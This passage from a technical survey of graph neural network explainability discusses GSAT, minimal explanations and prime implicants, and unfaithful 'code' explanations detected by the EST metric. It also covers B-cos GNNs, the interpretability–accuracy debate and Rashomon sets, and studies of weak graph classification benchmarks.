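On the BA-2Motifs graphs, only changes to the house or ring should affect the GNN's prediction, so Villia and colleagues measured the share of edits that touched either one. It was about 60% for CF² and for brute force, and between 27% and 45% for the other methods. They treat a low share as a fault in the explanation, but the fault may lie in the GNN, because every counterfactual here did change its prediction. If adding an edge far from the house changes the prediction, the counterfactual is faithful and reveals a weakness in the GNN.

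A counterfactual may be faithful to the GNN but useless as advice. GNNX-Bench found that counterfactual methods often produce graphs that violate the rules of their domain. For example, a counterfactual might show that a GNN would no longer classify a molecule as toxic if one of its carbon atoms had a fifth bond. An engineer can learn something about the GNN from this, but a chemist can't make the molecule.

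## Graph networks that produce their own explanations

Post-hoc methods have to run a finished GNN on altered graphs that look unlike its training data. A self-explaining graph network avoids this problem by learning to predict from selected parts of graphs from the start. It has two components. An extractor $e$ takes in the whole graph and selects a subgraph, and a classifier $g$ makes a prediction from that subgraph:

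$$f(G) = g(e(G)).$$

The subgraph $R = e(G)$ is also the explanation. The main argument for this design is that the classifier receives only $R$, so the prediction can't depend on anything the user doesn't see. If that is true, the explanation should be faithful without further checks.

### How GSAT selects edges

The standard example is Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), from Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. They didn't want to fix the size of an explanation in advance, because the parts of a molecule that make it insoluble in water can be as small as a chlorine atom or as large as a group with ten carbons. One molecule may also contain several such parts, far from each other. GSAT therefore limits how much information the subgraph carries instead of how many edges it has:

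$$\max_{G_S}\; I(G_S; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(G_S; G) \leq \gamma.$$

$I$ is mutual information, which GNNExplainer also uses. The subgraph $G_S$ should reveal as much as possible about the label $Y$, while revealing no more than $\gamma$ about the input graph $G$. This is called an information bottleneck. Neither quantity is practical to compute, so GSAT replaces both with bounds, which leads to the loss

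$$-\log g_Y(G_S) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(u,v) \in E} D(p_{uv}), \qquad D(p) = p\,(\log p - \log r) + (1-p)\big(\log(1-p) - \log(1-r)\big).$$

Here $g_Y(G_S)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and $p_{uv}$ is the probability of keeping the edge between $u$ and $v$. Each training step works as follows:

1. A GNN computes a list of numbers for every node.
2. For each edge, a small neural network turns the lists of its two end nodes into $p_{uv}$.
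3. GSAT keeps or drops each edge at random with that probability.
4. The same GNN, with a different final layer, classifies the remaining graph.
5. Training adjusts both components to reduce the loss.

The first term of the loss rewards correct predictions. The second adds a penalty $D$ for each edge. The penalty is zero when the edge's probability $p_{uv}$ equals $r$, a reference value that the designer chooses, and grows as $p_{uv}$ moves away from $r$ in either direction. With $r = 0.7$, the penalty is 0.36 for an edge that GSAT always keeps and 1.20 for one that it always drops. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalties relative to the first term.

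Suppose GSAT has to detect the triangle among applicants 2, 3 and 4 in the bank's graph. If all four edges have a probability of 0.7, the penalty is zero, but all three sides of the triangle are kept only 34% of the time. Raising their probabilities to 0.95 increases this to 86%, with a penalty of 0.60. Raising them to 1 means the triangle is always kept, with a penalty of 1.07. The edge between applicants 1 and 2 stays at 0.7, because changing it would add a penalty without improving the predictions. The triangle's edges therefore end up with higher probabilities than the other edge, and GSAT presents them as the explanation.

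Miao and Liu's team reported that GSAT matched known patterns up to 20% better than earlier methods across eight datasets, and predicted up to 5% more accurately. They attribute the improvement to training the two components together. A post-hoc explainer works with a GNN already trained on complete graphs, so its results depend heavily on which GNN is used. On a set of molecules called Mutag, PGExplainer and a similar method, GraphMask, found good explanations within the first five to ten passes through the data, but their explanations then got worse even though their training loss kept falling. A user who didn't already know the right explanation would have no reliable way to decide when to stop training.

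However, GSAT's predictions can also use information from outside the displayed subgraph. *i-WiViG* (2025), which discusses GSAT in the context of image recognition, explains that the trained network uses the probabilities as edge weights. An unselected edge therefore has a weight of about $r$, so in the example the classifier still receives its messages at 70% strength. The mask also multiplies only the adjacency matrix, so a readout that adds up all the nodes can use the features of nodes outside the explanation.

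Other designs separate the explanation from the rest of the graph more sharply. DIR keeps a fixed share of the graph, and SMGNN penalises the size of the explanation and pushes scores towards 0 or 1. But even a perfectly sharp separation may produce a poor explanation.

### The smallest subgraph with the same prediction

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, worked out which explanations these losses favour. Suppose GSAT gives every selected edge a score of exactly 1 and every other edge a score of exactly $r$. The unselected edges then cost nothing, and each selected edge costs $\log(1/r)$, so the loss becomes

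$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda\, |R| \log(1/r),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of selected edges. If the predictions are already perfect, the only way to reduce the loss is to select fewer edges. The best explanation is therefore the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction as the whole graph. The published paper calls this a minimal explanation, and an earlier version called it a trivial explanation.

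Minimal explanations can fail to distinguish two different rules. Consider "there is at least one edge" and "no node is isolated":

$$\exists x\, \exists y\, E(x,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\, \exists y\, E(x,y).$$

The bank's graph satisfies both rules. Applicants 3 and 4 and the edge between them, treated as a separate graph, also satisfy both, because there is an edge and neither node is isolated. No smaller part satisfies either rule, since a single node has no edge. The same is true of the other three edges, so both rules have the same four minimal explanations.

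This happens on every graph that satisfies both rules. Each edge is a minimal explanation of either prediction, and there are no others. Explanations from thousands of such graphs wouldn't help a user tell the rules apart, even if a global method combined them. But the rules can disagree on new graphs. If a fifth applicant joins without any guarantees, the graph still has an edge but now also has an isolated node.

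The explanation for that isolated node can also be odd. A user would expect it to show the fifth applicant, but applicant 2, who has three edges, is an equally valid minimal explanation, because any applicant is isolated when separated from the rest of the graph.

A prime implicant is a stricter kind of explanation that distinguishes the two rules. It is a subgraph $R$ for which every subgraph between $R$ and the full graph $G$ gets the same prediction, and no smaller part of $R$ has this property. For "there is at least one edge", any single edge is still enough. For "no node is isolated", the edge between applicants 3 and 4 no longer qualifies, because adding applicant 1 without any edges would change the prediction. The explanation has to give every applicant at least one edge, using either 1–2 and 3–4 or all three of applicant 2's edges.

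Prime implicants can be much larger, though. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, a prime implicant for "no node is isolated" needs at least 500 edges, because each edge covers only two nodes. Finding one is also intractable in general, because it may require checking the model's prediction on every subgraph.

Minimal explanations work well when a task depends on whether a graph contains a motif. A graph that contains a triangle still contains it after someone adds other nodes and edges, so the smallest subgraph with a triangle is also a prime implicant. Azzolin and colleagues prove a general version of this for positive predictions based on rules that use only "there exists". This supports using self-explaining networks to detect chemical groups. The proof doesn't cover negative predictions, such as "there is no triangle", for which any single node is a minimal explanation.

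Even on motif tasks, a minimal explanation may leave out relevant evidence. If a graph contains two separate triangles, one of them is sufficient to explain the prediction but not necessary, because the prediction stays the same when that triangle is removed and the other remains. For the rule "there is at least one edge", the only explanation that is both sufficient and necessary contains every edge.

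### A second channel for simple rules

Some rules are awkward to explain with any subgraph. Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red, and one graph has ten blue nodes and seven red. Its minimal explanation is a single blue node, because a graph with only that node has more blue than red. A prime implicant contains eight blue nodes, just enough to outnumber the seven red ones. Neither explains the prediction as clearly as the two counts do.

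The 2025 paper therefore proposes dual-channel GNNs, which combine a self-explaining network with a simple rule. In the experiments, the rule was a linear model applied to the sum of all the nodes' features,

$$\sigma\Big(W \sum_{u \in G} x_u\Big),$$

where $x_u$ lists the features of node $u$, $W$ contains the weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training keeps most of the weights small so that people can read the rule. A third component, designed so that its output can be written as a logical formula, combines the two channels. All three parts train together, and the model learns which channel to use.

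Azzolin and colleagues tested whether it chose correctly by switching off each channel in turn. The earlier version of the paper gives these accuracies, in per cent, for a dual-channel model built on GSAT:

| Task | Full model | Subgraph channel off | Rule channel off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there more red or more blue nodes? | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Are there at least two red nodes and a ring? | 100 | 50 | 60 |
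| Which motif does the graph contain? | 93 | 34 | 93 |

The model used the rule for colours, the subgraph for motifs, and both when the task required both. On the second task, the rule checked for two red nodes, so the displayed subgraph could focus on the ring.

Dividing the work this way sometimes improved accuracy on graphs that differed from the training data in size or construction. On the task with two red nodes and a ring, adding the rule raised SMGNN's accuracy from 55% to 93% on one such test set and from 75% to 98% on the other. On the motif task, however, the extra channel reduced SMGNN's accuracy on one such test set from 62% to 43%.

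The second channel can also show that a task doesn't need the graph's connections. On the AIDS molecules, the dual-channel version of GSAT relied on the rule alone, and its F1 score rose from 97 to 99. This agrees with Pluska and colleagues' finding that the number of atoms nearly determines the label. But a sum of node features can't show whether any node is isolated unless the features include each node's number of neighbours, so the original pair of rules remains a problem.

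### Correct predictions from irrelevant nodes

The analysis of minimal explanations assumes that the classifier would label every subgraph correctly. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards the extractor and the classifier only for being correct together. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that the two components can develop a code instead.

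Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, again with the task of deciding whether there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither of which has any edges. Those two nodes are the same in every graph, so they can't help with the task. But a self-explaining network could work like this:

| Colour counts | Extractor selects | Classifier predicts |
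|---|---|---|
| At least as many red as blue | Green node | Not more blue |
| More blue than red | Violet node | More blue |

The network classifies every graph correctly but always gives an irrelevant explanation. The extractor has access to the whole graph, so it can compare the red and blue nodes and encode the result in its choice of node, which the classifier only has to decode. The claim for the design is true in this case because the classifier uses only the displayed node, but the extractor made the comparison that determined the answer.

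The training loss doesn't discourage this solution. In the version of GSAT that scores nodes, each selected node adds $\log(1/r)$ to the loss, and every other node can have a score of $r$, which adds nothing. The code selects only one node, so its penalty is the lowest possible for an explanation that selects any nodes, and its predictions are perfect.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that the same can happen for GSAT, SMGNN and three other self-explaining designs. The theorem requires three conditions:

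- the graph fully determines the correct label;
- the extractor gives each node either the highest score or the lowest one the design uses;
- every graph contains a set of recurring nodes, with a different one available to represent each class.

A second theorem covers codes made of small subgraphs that need not appear in every graph. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, using them never increases the loss. With $r = 0.7$, the penalty would be 1.78 for a correct explanation consisting of a five-node house and 0.36 for a single-node code. Training may therefore favour the code, although the theorem shows only that this solution exists, not that training will find it.

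This weakens one of the arguments for training the components together. Joint training lets the classifier adapt to subgraphs, but it also lets the extractor and the classifier develop a code in which the choice of subgraph signals the label. A post-hoc explainer can't create a new code this way because the GNN is already trained, though it may exploit the GNN's odd responses to graphs unlike its training data. The problem is similar to leakage in concept bottleneck models, where a score for "steady job" can carry information about an applicant's district.

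### Explanations that contradict each other

Swapping green and violet in the code would give another perfect network. The first network would explain "more blue" with the violet node, and the second with the green node. The same explanation can therefore mean opposite things in two equally accurate networks. A user who compared them would at least have a warning that something was wrong.

A network can also be inconsistent with its own explanation. Suppose the first network predicts "more blue" and displays the violet node. If someone then runs the network on the violet node alone, the red and blue counts are both zero, so under the rule as written the result is "not more blue", the opposite of the prediction the violet node was supposed to explain. The extractor would also have to select the green node, which isn't there, so the procedure would need some way to handle a missing node.

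Running a network on its own explanation is therefore a useful check, but it catches only half of the cases here. An explanation containing only the green node also has equal counts, so the network selects that node again and repeats its original prediction. This explanation passes the check although it is as irrelevant as the violet one.

Explanations can also be unreliable because they include too much. Tai and colleagues found in 2025 that self-explaining networks tend to select redundant parts of the graph unless large explanations are strongly penalized. A stronger penalty reduces the redundancy but makes the network more likely to use a short code, so adjusting the penalty alone can't fix both faults.

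### Which metrics detect the problem

Azzolin and colleagues also show that unfaithful explanations of this kind can be induced deliberately, usually with little effect on accuracy. This allowed them to test existing faithfulness metrics on explanations they knew to be unfaithful. Earlier tests had mostly relied on known patterns or on gradually randomised explanations.

They also proposed a new metric, the extension sufficiency test (EST):

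$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big).$$

EST keeps the explanation $R$ and adds back different parts of the original graph $G$ to make a series of test graphs $G'$. The distance $d$ measures how much the prediction changes, and EST reports the largest change. A good score requires every graph between $R$ and $G$ to get the same prediction, which is also the first condition for a prime implicant. There are usually too many such graphs to test, so the main experiments allowed each metric only 50 altered graphs per explanation.

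The colour example shows why the choice of test graphs matters. Suppose a graph has three red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node, and the explanation is the green node. Removing edges never changes the colour counts, so a metric that removes only edges will accept the explanation. Removing everything except the green node also leaves the prediction unchanged. But EST can test the green node together with one blue node. This graph has more blue nodes than red, so the prediction changes and EST rejects the explanation.

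The table shows how often each metric rejected the explanations known to be unfaithful, as a range of percentages across GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. "Swap" is an older metric that replaces everything outside the explanation with parts of another graph.

| Data | Fidelity-minus | Fidelity-plus | Robust Fidelity-minus | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
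| Handwritten digits | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG molecules | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

Fidelity-plus did especially badly on the molecules. A classifier that relies on a code will often change its prediction when that code is missing. The explanation then looks necessary, even though it doesn't show which parts of the molecule determined the prediction.

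EST was the most consistent metric, but it missed about half of the unfaithful explanations on the coloured nodes. Testing more graphs raised its rejection rate to about 65% in one experiment. The swap metric did slightly better on the molecules, but it also rejected some explanations that contained all the relevant information. A metric that rejected everything would score 100% in this table, so a high rejection rate is only useful if the metric also accepts good explanations.

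EST can make that mistake too, because it also relies on altered graphs. Azzolin and colleagues accept some false alarms so that they miss fewer unfaithful explanations. That may suit an auditor, but a rejection is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that a network is using a code.

### How often it happens in ordinary training

The researchers also trained the networks normally, without trying to make their explanations unfaithful. They chose settings that favoured small explanations. These are the percentages of explanations that EST rejected, with a dash where a network was too inaccurate to analyse:

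| Data | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 59.3 | 70.2 | 86.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4 | – | 99.5 |
| MUTAG molecules | 64.5 | – | 75.2 |
| Sentences | 0.0 | 49.5 | 4.3 |

In seven of the ten cases analysed, EST rejected about half or more of the explanations. In the examples the researchers looked at, networks trained on coloured nodes sometimes highlighted the green and violet ones. SMGNN classified 86.8% of the digit images correctly but highlighted background pixels. On the sentences, DIR highlighted punctuation and common words with little meaning. The molecule explanations often showed single atoms that gave little information about the label, instead of chemical groups.

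These percentages don't measure how often networks develop codes. EST may reject an explanation because it leaves out some of the relevant evidence, or because the test graphs are unfamiliar. The results also may not apply to networks that keep more of the graph. DIR normally keeps a large share, but the researchers reduced this from 50% to 1% on the coloured nodes and from 60% to 10% on the sentences. Its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points in each case, so users who want short explanations have a reason to choose such settings.

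Some networks did give useful explanations. GSAT picked out the digits in the images, and SMGNN highlighted emotional words in the sentences. GSAT's perfect result on the sentences is less impressive, because GSAT selected every word. An explanation that contains the whole graph always passes EST, since there is nothing left to add. EST therefore can't detect redundancy, so an auditor also has to consider the size of the explanations.

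The same network design can give reliable explanations on one dataset and misleading ones on another, and you can't tell which from its accuracy. Agreement with a known pattern isn't enough to show that an explanation is reliable either. In a separate experiment, the researchers produced explanations that closely matched what people expected, but the networks also relied on features that the explanations omitted.

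### Splitting the output exactly

Another approach is to remove the extractor and make the whole network easier to trace. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, present a GNN whose output is an exact sum of contributions from each feature of each node. It replaces the usual neural-network units with B-cos units, which compute

$$b(x) = \|x\|\; |\cos(x,w)|^B\; \text{sgn}\big(\cos(x,w)\big).$$

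Here $x$ is the input, $\|x\|$ is its length as a vector, and $w$ is a list of weights scaled to have length 1. The cosine measures how closely $x$ and $w$ point in the same direction, and $\text{sgn}$ gives the cosine's sign. The designer chooses $B$, which is at least 1. Larger values of $B$ make the output small unless the input closely matches the weights.

Since $\|x\| \cos(x,w)$ is the ordinary weighted sum $w \cdot x$, the formula can be rewritten as

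$$b(x) = \Big(|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\, w\Big) \cdot x.$$

A B-cos unit applies a linear rule whose weights depend on the input. Stacking these units preserves this form, and so does adding up messages from neighbours. The entire network therefore reduces to one set of weights for each graph. Multiplying each feature by its weight gives contributions that add up exactly to the output.

Suppose a single B-cos unit with $B = 2$ estimates an applicant's risk from missed payments and years with the bank. Its weights are 1 for missed payments and 0 for years. The network first adds the applicant's features to those of two guarantors, P and Q:

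| Person | Missed payments | Years with the bank | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| P | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Q | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 1.8 |

The combined input $(3,4)$ has length 5, and its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is $5 \times 0.6^2 = 1.8$. For this input, the effective weight on missed payments is 0.6, which gives the contributions in the last column.

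Groß and colleagues built a B-cos version of GIN and compared it with an ordinary GIN, running each experiment from five random starting points. They report small losses in accuracy for the B-cos version. On three datasets with known patterns, they also compared its explanations with those of GSAT, GNNExplainer and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is a post-hoc method that adds up gradients as the input changes from zero to its actual value. They report that the B-cos explanations agreed best with the known patterns overall. Each explanation needs only one forward and one backward pass, and they describe this as orders of magnitude faster than post-hoc methods that run a separate optimisation.

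One of the datasets tests whether a model can combine features and connections. Each molecule has a benzene ring that carries two halogen atoms, and the model has to identify their element (chlorine, fluorine or bromine) and their relative position (one of three). The element is visible only in the node features and the position only in the connections, so the model needs both to identify all nine classes. This is a more convincing test than a dataset that a model can solve by counting atoms.

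The comparison with GSAT needs some caution, because the researchers retrained GSAT in their own setup and couldn't reproduce its published accuracy on every dataset. Agreement with known patterns measures how plausible an explanation is, so the stronger argument for the faithfulness of B-cos networks is that the contributions come from the calculation that produced the output.

### Is an exact split understandable?

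An exact split can still mislead people about what would change the output. In the loan example, Q contributes 0, but without Q the combined input would be $(3,0)$, its cosine would be 1, and the output would rise from 1.8 to 3. Q lowers the applicant's risk by reducing the weight on everyone else's missed payments. The contributions show how the final weights divided the output, but not why the weights had those values. A Shapley calculation that sets the features of left-out people to zero would give Q a contribution of about −0.7.

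Contributions can also add up exactly to the output without being informative. For example, a method could assign the entire output to one node and zero to all the others. Groß and colleagues point out that ordinary networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, allow a similar split. They argue that B-cos contributions are more meaningful because a unit produces a large output only when its input closely matches its weights.

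Alignment doesn't rule out irrelevant explanations. Suppose a B-cos unit with $B = 2$ receives the counts of red, blue and green nodes, and has a non-zero weight only for green. With two red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node, its output is 1/3. With four red nodes instead of two, the output falls to about 0.22. In both cases, the method attributes the whole output to the green node, although only the red count changed. A trained network might not contain such a unit, but the example shows that an exact contribution can leave out the influence of other nodes.

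A simpler problem is that a feature with a value of zero always contributes zero, so an applicant's clean record can never appear as a reason for a low risk. Groß and colleagues had a similar problem with images, where a dark patch has a brightness near zero. They added a second feature equal to 1 minus the brightness, so that dark patches could contribute too. A bank could likewise add a column for "no missed payments", but its analysts would have to realise that it was needed.

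A large graph may have thousands of contributions. To make the explanation readable, Groß and colleagues rank the nodes by total contribution and display either a fixed number of them or the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the output. The displayed contributions no longer add up to the full output, and small contributions that matter together may be left out. Users can still inspect the complete list, but the weights behind it apply only to that graph.

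## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

B-cos networks lose some accuracy in exchange for exact contributions. On NCI1, the set of molecules labelled by activity against cancer, Groß and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.72 for the B-cos version of GIN and 0.80 for the ordinary version. Many researchers expect any interpretable model to lose some accuracy in this way.

A well-known chart in a 2016 funding announcement from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, illustrates that belief. It shows accuracy falling smoothly as learning methods become easier to explain. Rudin calls the chart fictional because it isn't based on any data and its axes have no units. She also doubts that anyone could draw a fair version. Comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network would partly measure 34 years of progress in algorithms. Anyone can create a trade-off by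 removing parts of a complex model until it becomes less accurate, but analysts with a real problem to solve don't work that way.

Rudin also objects that the chart assumes a fixed dataset. In her work on New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again, and their most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features. Interpretability can therefore improve accuracy during a project. However, a team could also use an interpretable model to clean its data and then train an opaque model on the cleaned data, so this argument doesn't establish which kind should make the final predictions.

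### Evidence from tables

In Rudin's best-known comparison, COMPAS and the three-rule CORELS list had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the result doesn't show how CORELS would compare with a boosted tree ensemble or a neural network. Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well, under many definitions of re-arrest. She also cites work on medical records in which logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, matched deep neural networks. appliedAI's *interpretability tradeoff*, a set of seminar slides, reports that the 2HELPS2B seizure score is as accurate as the best alternatives.

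In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model that people could read in full, and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and opaque models on these data.

In Selbæk and Hammer's 2026 experiment, additive predictors built from the best explanation method scored 0.022 lower on average than the opaque models, which gives a rough estimate of the loss from leaving out interactions. An additive model trained directly on the outcomes might have done better. The average gap is small, but the gap on a particular dataset could be larger.

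Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), measured both accuracy and how well people understood the models, using two public tables, one on Portuguese students at risk of failing and the other on house prices in King County, Washington. Interpretable and opaque models had about the same overall accuracy. The opaque models did better only on task-specific measures, such as precision among the quarter of cases the model scored highest, which would matter to a school that can tutor only a quarter of its students.

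Ties are one possible reason for such a difference. Suppose two models pick out the same 40 students in a year group of 100, and 30 of those 40 are at risk. The models have the same accuracy. If one model is a small tree that puts all 40 students in one leaf, the students get the same score, and a school with 25 places has to choose among them at random. On average, about 19 places will go to students at risk. If the other model gives finer scores, the school could fill all 25 places with students at risk.

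Bell and colleagues also asked people to predict a model's output and to name the feature that mattered most to it. They found no statistically significant difference between the interpretable and opaque models, though opaque models had the best results on both tasks. People who saw a decision tree often named the feature at its root, even when another feature mattered more. A readable model therefore doesn't guarantee that its users will understand it. But predicting an output is different from knowing how the model reached it, and an auditor can still use the tree to trace a decision.

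Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns are already meaningful. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argue that images and language are different. Researchers spent decades designing features for these inputs by hand, and then deep networks that learned their own features clearly outperformed that work. Crook and colleagues conclude that some domains contain patterns too complex for simple models to learn. Their claim that a trade-off exists for *some* tasks is compatible with Rudin's claim that it isn't *necessary*, but they and Rudin disagree about how much can be gained from better feature design.

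### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for the results on tables is the Rashomon set, the collection of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, f : \text{error}(f) \leq \text{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\},$$

where $f^*$ is the most accurate model available. Suppose the bank's best model is wrong about 20% of 1,000 held-out applicants. The standard error of that figure is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points, so the bank has little reason to prefer this model to one that is wrong about 21%. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, both models are in the set.

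A larger set of accurate models is more likely to include a simple one. If one accurate model in a thousand were simple, and the models were independent, a set of 100 would include a simple one about 10% of the time, and a set of 5,000 more than 99% of the time. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same table of data.

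Real models aren't independent, though, and all the accurate ones may rely on something that no simple model can express. For example, thousands of GNNs may recognise the fraud pattern "some neighbour has at least two flagged neighbours", but that doesn't make it any more likely that an ordinary decision tree could recognise it using only each account's own features. Rudin words her claim cautiously, saying that a large set "probably" contains interpretable models and that they may be hard to find.

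Models in the set can also treat individuals very differently. Two models that are each wrong about 20% of applicants disagree about 40% of them if their errors never overlap. Choosing a simple model can therefore change who gets a loan, even if it doesn't reduce overall accuracy. Rudin sees the variety of models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them.

### Graph models that ignore the edges

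Comparisons on graphs have an additional problem, because a model may be able to predict the labels without using the connections. Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, tested this by comparing five GNNs with baselines that ignored the edges. On most of the chemical datasets, the baseline counted the atoms or other node types in each graph and passed the counts to a small neural network. For ENZYMES and the social networks, it processed each node separately and added up the results. The researchers gave every model the same features and the same data splits, and carried out more than 47,000 training runs. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

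| Model | D&D | PROTEINS | ENZYMES | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without edges | 78.4 | 75.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 |
| Best of the five GNNs | 76.6 | 73.7 | 59.6 | 80.0 |

The baseline came first on all three protein datasets, but its lead on D&D and PROTEINS was smaller than the variation between test splits, so those two results are better described as ties. On NCI1, it was ten points behind. Even with 10,000 hidden units, its training accuracy on NCI1 was only about 67%, while GIN could fit the training data almost perfectly. The edges in NCI1 therefore contain information that is missing from the atom counts.

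Some apparent gains from GNNs came from very simple information about the edges. On IMDB-BINARY, a set of film actors' networks, the baseline scored 50.7% when the nodes had no features. Giving it each node's number of neighbours raised the score to 70.8%, close to GIN's 71.2%. An ordinary table could include the neighbour count as a column. On COLLAB, a set of researchers' collaboration networks, GIN still led by 75.6% to 70.2%.

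Errica and colleagues point out that a tie could mean either that the task doesn't need the connections or that the GNNs are failing to use them. They lean towards the second explanation for the protein data, because chemists know that structure affects molecular properties. *On Graph Classification Networks, Datasets and Baselines* (2019) reported that a simple neural network, and a graph network whose message-passing layers kept their random starting weights, beat most earlier methods.

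In *Position*, a paper on the poor quality of graph benchmarks, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) also replaced the edges with a Cayley graph, a regular pattern of connections that has nothing to do with the molecule. They tested three GNNs on three sets of molecules, and in five of the nine cases the GNN did at least as well with the Cayley graph as with the real bonds. On one set, BBBP, a model with no edges scored 64.9 on a ranking measure where 50 is chance, while a GNN called GraphConv scored 64.1 with the real bonds. The other two GNNs scored about 66.7.

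These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Each score is an average of only three runs, and one score had a standard deviation of more than 12 points. The networks were also not very accurate. On MolHIV, a set of molecules tested against HIV, the best one scored 69.7, while Groß and colleagues' B-cos network reached 79.1 on its validation data. The less accurate networks may have made poor use of the real bonds, in which case their scores can't show that the bonds are useless.

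Irrelevant edges can also make a GNN worse. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues cite earlier work in which GNNs learned accidental patterns in the edges, while models that used only the node features generalised better. They recommend reporting the accuracy of a well-tuned model without edges for every graph benchmark.

### How RINGS tests a dataset

Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, developed a framework called RINGS that tests the dataset instead of the model. It checks whether a task needs both the node features and the connections by damaging one at a time:

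1. Make three versions of the dataset with altered edges: one with no edges, one with an edge between every pair of nodes, and one with random edges.
2. Make two versions with altered features: one with random features and one in which each node's features only identify that node.
3. Tune three standard GNNs on the original and on each altered version, and keep the best GNN for each.
4. Train each of these 100 times from different starting points, and compare the resulting scores.

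The comparison in the last step uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \big| F_{\text{original}}(x) - F_{\text{altered}}(x) \big|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of runs that score at most $x$. If 90% of the runs on random edges score below 80%, but only 30% of the runs on real edges do, $D$ is at least 0.6. A significance test then checks whether a difference this large could easily be due to chance. If a task needs both kinds of information, the original should beat all five altered versions.

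Only three of the 13 datasets met this standard: COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1. For five others, including AIDS, D&D and PROTEINS, there was no evidence that either the features or the connections were needed. GNNs did better on D&D with random edges than with the real ones, and better on ENZYMES with no edges than with the real ones. These findings agree with Errica and colleagues' results on the protein data and NCI1. They conflict with the Cayley results on MolHIV, where 100 runs of tuned networks are better evidence than three runs of weaker ones.

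RINGS has a second measure, which doesn't involve training. It computes the distance between every two nodes in the graph, $D_S$, and in their features, $D_F$. After rescaling both so that the largest distance is 1, it takes the average difference:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{i \neq j} \big| D_S(i,j) - D_F(i,j) \big|.$$

For the bank's four applicants, suppose $D_S$ is based on the number of steps between two people and $D_F$ on the difference in their missed payments. (Coupette and colleagues use a more elaborate graph distance.) The two distances differ by 0.5 for three of the six pairs and are equal for the others, so $\gamma$ is 0.25. A value near zero means the connections mostly repeat what the features already show. A high value doesn't mean that the connections or the features are useful, since random features would also give distances that differ from the graph's.

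Coupette and colleagues combine these measures and recommend keeping only MolHIV, NCI1 and Peptides, retiring five other datasets, and finding better tasks for the remaining five. They would retire COLLAB, for example, because its connections and features both have too little variety.

The training test still depends on what GNNs can learn. Suppose the label is whether a graph is one ring of six nodes or two separate triangles, and the nodes have no useful features. Standard GNNs would do no better with the real connections than with none, so RINGS would wrongly classify the connections as uninformative. A failed test shows that the standard GNNs didn't benefit from the connections, but another kind of model might.

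### What benchmark results can show

These findings weaken claims for both interpretable models and GNNs. Pluska and colleagues' iterated trees slightly outscored a GCN on PROTEINS, and SymGraph's single tree outscored GIN there. But Errica and colleagues' baseline also beat five GNNs on that dataset without using any edges, so success on PROTEINS doesn't show that a model can handle connections. Similarly, a GNN's high score on D&D doesn't show that the model needed the connections.

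NCI1 is a better test. SymGraph's single tree scored 4.4 points below GIN on it. If we take Errica and colleagues' 69.8% as the score without edges, the tree achieved roughly three-fifths of GIN's improvement over that score, although the two studies used different data splits. SymGraph's random forest beat GIN using the same patterns as the single tree, so the patterns were adequate, and accuracy fell because the final step was limited to one readable tree.

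Uneven tuning can also create or hide gaps of this size. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues enlarged and retuned a standard GNN on a large set of molecules, and its error fell from 0.120 to 0.091. Researchers had cited the higher figure since 2021 as evidence that newer designs were better. Small datasets add noise. MUTAG has only 188 molecules, so in a ten-way split one extra error changes the test score by about five percentage points.

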